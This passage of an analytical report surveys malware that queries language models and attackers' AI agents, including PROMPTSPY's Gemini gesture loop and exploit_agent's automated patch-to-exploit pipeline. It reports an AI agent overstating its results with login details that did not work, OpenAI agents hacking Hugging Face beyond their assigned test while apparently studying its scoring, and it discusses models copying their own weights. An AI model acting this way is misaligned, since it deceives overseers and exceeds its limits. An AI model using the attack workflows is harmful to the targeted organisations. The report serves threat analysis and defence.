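| LameHug | No | No, only the exact commands | No | The attackers, in two prompts |
| PromptLock | Yes, the type of computer and its files | Partly: which files, and one of three attacks | Yes, a log of each script | The researchers |
| PROMPTFLUX | No | No, only how to rewrite the code | No | The author |
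| HONESTCUE | No | No | No | The author |
| QUIETVAULT | Yes, through the victim's AI assistant | Partly: how to search | Yes, inside the assistant | The attackers |
| PROMPTSPY | Yes, the layout of the screen | Yes, among taps, swipes and similar gestures | Yes, in the next description of the screen | A person, through a separate part of the program |

In six of the ten programs, the model receives no information about the machine, chooses no action and gets no report of the results. A person set the goal in all ten, so the question about goals does not separate agents from other programs. The question is still useful because a broad goal leaves more for the model to decide. HONESTCUE's prompt, for example, specifies one short routine and leaves the model almost nothing to decide.

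PromptLock runs its four stages in a fixed order, and its model cannot return to the list of files if its first selection is poor. The model receives a log after each script, as an agent would, but uses it only to repair that script.

QUIETVAULT uses an agent for one step of its theft. It sends one fixed prompt, much as LameHug does, but to coding assistants that are already agents. Claude Code, for example, can search a folder, read what it finds and decide where to look next.

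Later programs were not always more agent-like than earlier ones. In August 2023, EyeSpy's model received information about the computer and chose what to record. HONESTCUE, which Google found two years later, uses a model that does neither. Their developers had different aims, and a developer who only wants to hide a downloader does not need an agent.

### PROMPTSPY's loop

ESET identified PROMPTSPY in February 2026 and reported one use of Gemini. The malware had the model pin the malicious app in Android's list of recent apps, which helps the app to keep running. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed the program further for its May 2026 report. The loop has four steps:

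1. PROMPTSPY reads the layout of the current screen through Android's accessibility service, which exists so that screen readers and similar apps can help people with disabilities.
2. It sends the layout to Gemini as structured text, together with a fixed prompt and a goal.
3. Gemini returns a type of gesture and the coordinates at which to perform it.
4. PROMPTSPY performs the gesture, which changes the screen, and the cycle begins again.

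The fixed prompt includes rules meant to reduce made-up answers. If Gemini returned the position of a button that did not exist, the malware would tap whatever was there.

Gemini is more useful to PROMPTSPY than Qwen is to LameHug. Phone makers arrange their menus differently, so a fixed series of taps that pins an app on one phone may open the wrong menu on another. A model given the current layout can find the right button on a phone the author never tested. Code that searches the layout for a particular label would be faster and would not need Gemini, but someone would have to keep it up to date for many phones and languages.

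Google Threat Intelligence Group infers that the malware's author probably designed the loop for several kinds of interaction with the phone, not only pinning an app, because a separate routine adds the goal to the fixed prompt. The inference is reasonable, since an author who only wanted to pin the app could have written that goal into the prompt itself. The module's name, GeminiAutomationAgent, also suggests a general tool. But Google does not report any other goal that the operators used, so its finding is about what the design would allow, whereas ESET's is about something the malware does.

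Some PROMPTSPY features that Google calls "AI-enabled" do not appear to need a model, because ordinary code can do the same things. The malware can record a victim's PIN or lock pattern and replay it to unlock the phone. It can also find the "Uninstall" button and cover it with an invisible layer that blocks the user's taps. Google writes that malware of this type can act without human supervision, but PROMPTSPY's operators can still intervene. They can relaunch it remotely, and it connects to a relay server for VNC, a system for viewing and controlling a screen remotely. A person could therefore do by hand what Gemini does.

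PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini keys, VNC server and other infrastructure through the command-and-control channel, without reinstalling the malware. LameHug eventually lost all its tokens, but PROMPTSPY can keep receiving new keys as long as the phone can reach the operators' server. Defenders can stop the delivery of new keys by blocking that server, and Google can look for the malware's fixed prompt in requests from new accounts.

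There is little evidence of PROMPTSPY victims, and Google's analysis describes no infected phones. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play. Android users can install apps from other places, so its absence from Google Play is weak evidence that nobody was infected. PROMPTSPY shows that an agent can work inside malware, but it is weaker evidence that attackers have gained anything from one.

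### Agents that run on the attackers' side

An attacker can also keep the agent on a server and have it attack other computers over the internet. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored, had used Claude Code in this way against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the total work, including most of the technical work. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

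The agent kept track of the attack in markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. An agent needs such notes because a model does not remember earlier requests unless the software supplies them again. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, warns that an agent with such a memory could steal data a little at a time, almost undetectably. That is possible, but Google's November 2026 report concluded that the agents Google later observed "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

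By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a suspected Chinese group use two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group connected Hexstrike to a database of findings about the target, and the agent used these to decide which scanning program to run next. Strix used several agents to find and verify weaknesses.

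The case that received the most attention in Google's September report was a theft of login credentials, which Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions and some prepared playbooks (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials belonging to third parties. They fixed technical problems and changed the internet addresses they used without help from an operator. The addresses belonged to the victim, so the traffic looked legitimate.

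The campaign took less than six hours from planning to completion and compromised thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. Nobody has published a comparable result for PROMPTSPY or LameHug.

All of these systems meet the definition of an agent because their models use the results of scans and attempted attacks to choose what to do next. People still set the goals, as IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* points out about the six-hour theft, in which a person wrote the prompt and the instructions.

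### What changed between September and November 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy* on 8 September. The report described the six-hour theft but said the group had not yet seen attackers "deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". On 16 November the group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of security flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

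The new evidence came from a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, a system connected to several commercial and locally run models. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. An update changes the faulty code, so the comparison can reveal the fault. The system then drafts an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the fault, and launches it automatically. The exploit works only against organisations that have not yet installed the update.

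| | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | The six-hour theft of credentials | exploit_agent |
| What people did | Broke into the cloud infrastructure, wrote the prompt and instructions, supplied playbooks | Installed the system and supplied API keys |
| What the agents did | Scanned, collected credentials, fixed technical problems, changed addresses | Found flaws from updates, wrote exploits, launched them |
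| Evidence of harm | Thousands of compromised credentials | Stolen data on the same server |
| Google's conclusion | No fully autonomous pipeline seen in use | Discovery and exploitation fully automated for the first time |

The change is therefore narrower than the two headlines suggest. By September, Google had already seen agents run a large theft with little supervision. In November, it also reported one system that worked out how to attack a program, wrote the attack and launched it without anyone approving the steps. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, made a similar comparison with the group's May report when she spoke to Information Age. In May, a model had helped attackers find a flaw and write an exploit, while in the new case models also carried out the exploitation.

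A person set things up in both cases, so that cannot be the difference between them. According to IBTimes UK, the six-hour theft was not fully autonomous because a person wrote the prompt and instructions. By that standard, exploit_agent would not be fully autonomous either, because somebody installed it, connected it to models and decided that it should look for flaws in web applications. The phrase "without a human in the loop" makes sense only if it refers to the steps after this setup.

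Some accounts went further than Google's finding. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that AI ran every stage of the attack without human involvement, but the sentence he quotes from the report covers only discovery and exploitation. After an exploit works, attackers usually search the internal network and steal data. The server did contain scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server), but the published findings do not establish that the agents ran those scripts by themselves.

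The link between exploit_agent and the stolen data is also uncertain. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by the system led to any particular theft. The operator could have stolen the data by other means and kept it on the same machine. Vanderlee described the exploitation to Information Age as a way "to gain unauthorised access to organisations", which suggests Google thinks it worked, but an outsider can't check this without a victim or an exploit to examine.

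*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a comment in one of the server's configuration files says the keys were for an "exploit_agent pilot". The operator may therefore have been testing the system, although it attacked real websites. The claim that the hackers spoke Russian is based on the comments, which were in Russian. Google did not name a group or a state.

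Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings as the start of an era. One exposed server is weak evidence for that, but the November report also describes several attackers using other agent tools in live intrusions, so exploit_agent is the most automated example of a wider practice.

Agents had also attacked a company earlier without a person directing each step. Otto mentions that OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents had been taking part in a test of hacking ability and seemed mainly to be trying to understand how it was scored. OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. Google's claim holds for attackers who set out to break into organisations, but the Hugging Face incident is a better example of agents going beyond the goal people had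 given them.

### Does malware gain an agent, or do agents replace malware?

One description of how malware and agents are converging is that malware will contain an agent that finds its way around each infected machine. The other is that agents on attackers' servers will take over much of the work that malware used to do.

PROMPTSPY is much better evidence of agents inside malware than PROMPTFLUX and LameHug, which Google described in November 2025 as a significant step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware". The models those two programs query receive no information about the machine to which they could adapt. CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four models before it selects its next step, is also evidence of a move towards agents, and the earlier EyeSpy and PromptLock demonstrations included parts of the idea. An agent on the machine also has a practical advantage, since it can keep reading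 the screen or the files directly.

This group consists mostly of demonstrations and programs with no published victims. QUIETVAULT is the exception, but its borrowed agents contributed only a small share of the stolen secrets. Recovering from errors is much of an agent's purpose, and the laboratory trojan in *Tiny Enough to Break In* could not do it.

The evidence that agents are taking over malware's work comes from actual intrusions. Besides the six-hour theft, Google found an exposed server running a system called Recon, which organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group, quoted by Help Net Security, saw this as a move from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and similar data from the computer it infects. QUIETVAULT, for example, could run only after a developer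 installed a poisoned package, whereas an agent can search servers across the internet for exposed secrets without first infecting a developer's computer.

The use of ready-made agent tools has also spread. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used one called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Riley reports that an attacker used another, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and that somebody used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that CAIRN's agents observe their surroundings, assess what they have learned, decide what to do and then act. This is almost exactly the cycle that most runtime-query malware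 lacks. These agent tools were originally made for penetration testers, so an attacker doesn't have to invent the cycle.

An agent on a server avoids several problems that weakened the earlier malware. The file on the victim's computer, if there is one, need not contain a key or a prompt, so the searches that uncovered MalTerminal would find nothing. The operator can repair the agent or switch it to another model without updating infected machines. Failed code is also less of a problem, because the agent can test an exploit or try another target. An exploit that worked on only 2 per cent of 1,000 vulnerable websites would still give access to 20 of them. Vanderlee expects the greater reach of such campaigns to make up for lower success rates.

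This advantage is limited because model-written exploits can fail very often. After updates for two flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites, came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Otto reports that most were probably AI-generated. Each failed attempt against a real target also gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker, which is one reason Google considers the current tools easy to detect.

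Agents tend to need much more access to models than LameHug needed for its two prompts. In September, Google named the cost of models and computing as one of the main obstacles for attackers. Attackers can reduce that cost by stealing access. Mandiant dealt with cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account, and Help Net Security reports that the worst cases reached $1 million. One network of infected computers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to models in about 24 hours, before the owner or provider cancelled the credentials. Providers can therefore still interrupt an agent by closing accounts, as they could with LameHug, but they cannot switch off local models, which exploit_agent also used.

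Google's figures on security flaws are weaker evidence for the rise of agents. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. More capable models may have contributed, but exploit_agent cannot explain the increase, because it starts from a fix that is already out. Riley reports that a campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, hit hundreds of organisations and that one intrusion gained full control of a company's network within minutes. The attackers are thought to have used models to build their exploits, but it is unclear how much of the attack an agent directed.

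On current evidence, a takeover by agents is the better description, although the agents' operators still use conventional malware. exploit_agent's server held scripts for installing webshells, which are malware. In September Google described a Chinese espionage group that had Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex write exploits and correct errors, then used a program called Shai-Hulud to control infected machines and collect credentials. Agents have taken over parts of the searching, planning and exploit writing. Conventional programs still maintain access after the attacker gets in, and they do so more reliably than a model would.

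The two descriptions could also mean much the same thing in practice. An attacker could have an agent on a server direct an ordinary backdoor through the usual command-and-control channel. The agent would receive results from the victim's machine and choose the next command, so the combined system would behave like malware with an agent inside, even though that machine would never contact a model. An analyst who examined only the backdoor might be unable to tell whether a person or an agent sent the commands, except perhaps by their speed.

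That possibility also limits what can be learned from the known cases. Google found both Recon and exploit_agent because their operators had left servers exposed. A careful attacker would not leave a server exposed, and the malware recovered from a victim would not contain the evidence that LameHug did. Public counts may therefore miss agents on well-protected servers even more often than they miss malware that queries a model.

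### Programs that copy themselves and models that copy themselves

Some of the malware described here can copy itself, but the language model it queries does not spread with it and stays on its provider's servers. LLMorpher and the 2024 laboratory worm put copies of their own code in new places, and PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to removable drives.

A model that copied itself would have to copy its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. This is much harder than copying malware that only queries a model. The agent would first need access to the weight files, which users of a hosted model such as Gemini do not have. It would then have to transfer them, find a machine with enough memory and start the model there. If it succeeded, closing an account would not stop the new copy. Defenders would have to find and shut down the machine running it.

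None of the programs in the table copied a model's weights, and the published findings on GTG-1002, the six-hour theft and exploit_agent contain no report of those agents doing so. exploit_agent used locally hosted models, but nothing suggests that a model had moved itself there.

The nearest cases involve people moving or stealing models for their own purposes. The China-linked group UNC6508 is suspected of running a model on hijacked cloud systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) explains that this hid the group's requests from commercial AI providers. According to Riley, extortionists stole a healthcare company's own model and its drug research, then threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

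Very small models could blur the distinction between malware that uses a model and a model that copies itself. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* proposes malware that carries a model inside its own file, so every copy would include the weights. Ordinary code could copy the model, as a virus copies any other data it contains, without any decision by the model. Like a model that had copied itself, such malware would not depend on a provider, but it would not need an AI agent.
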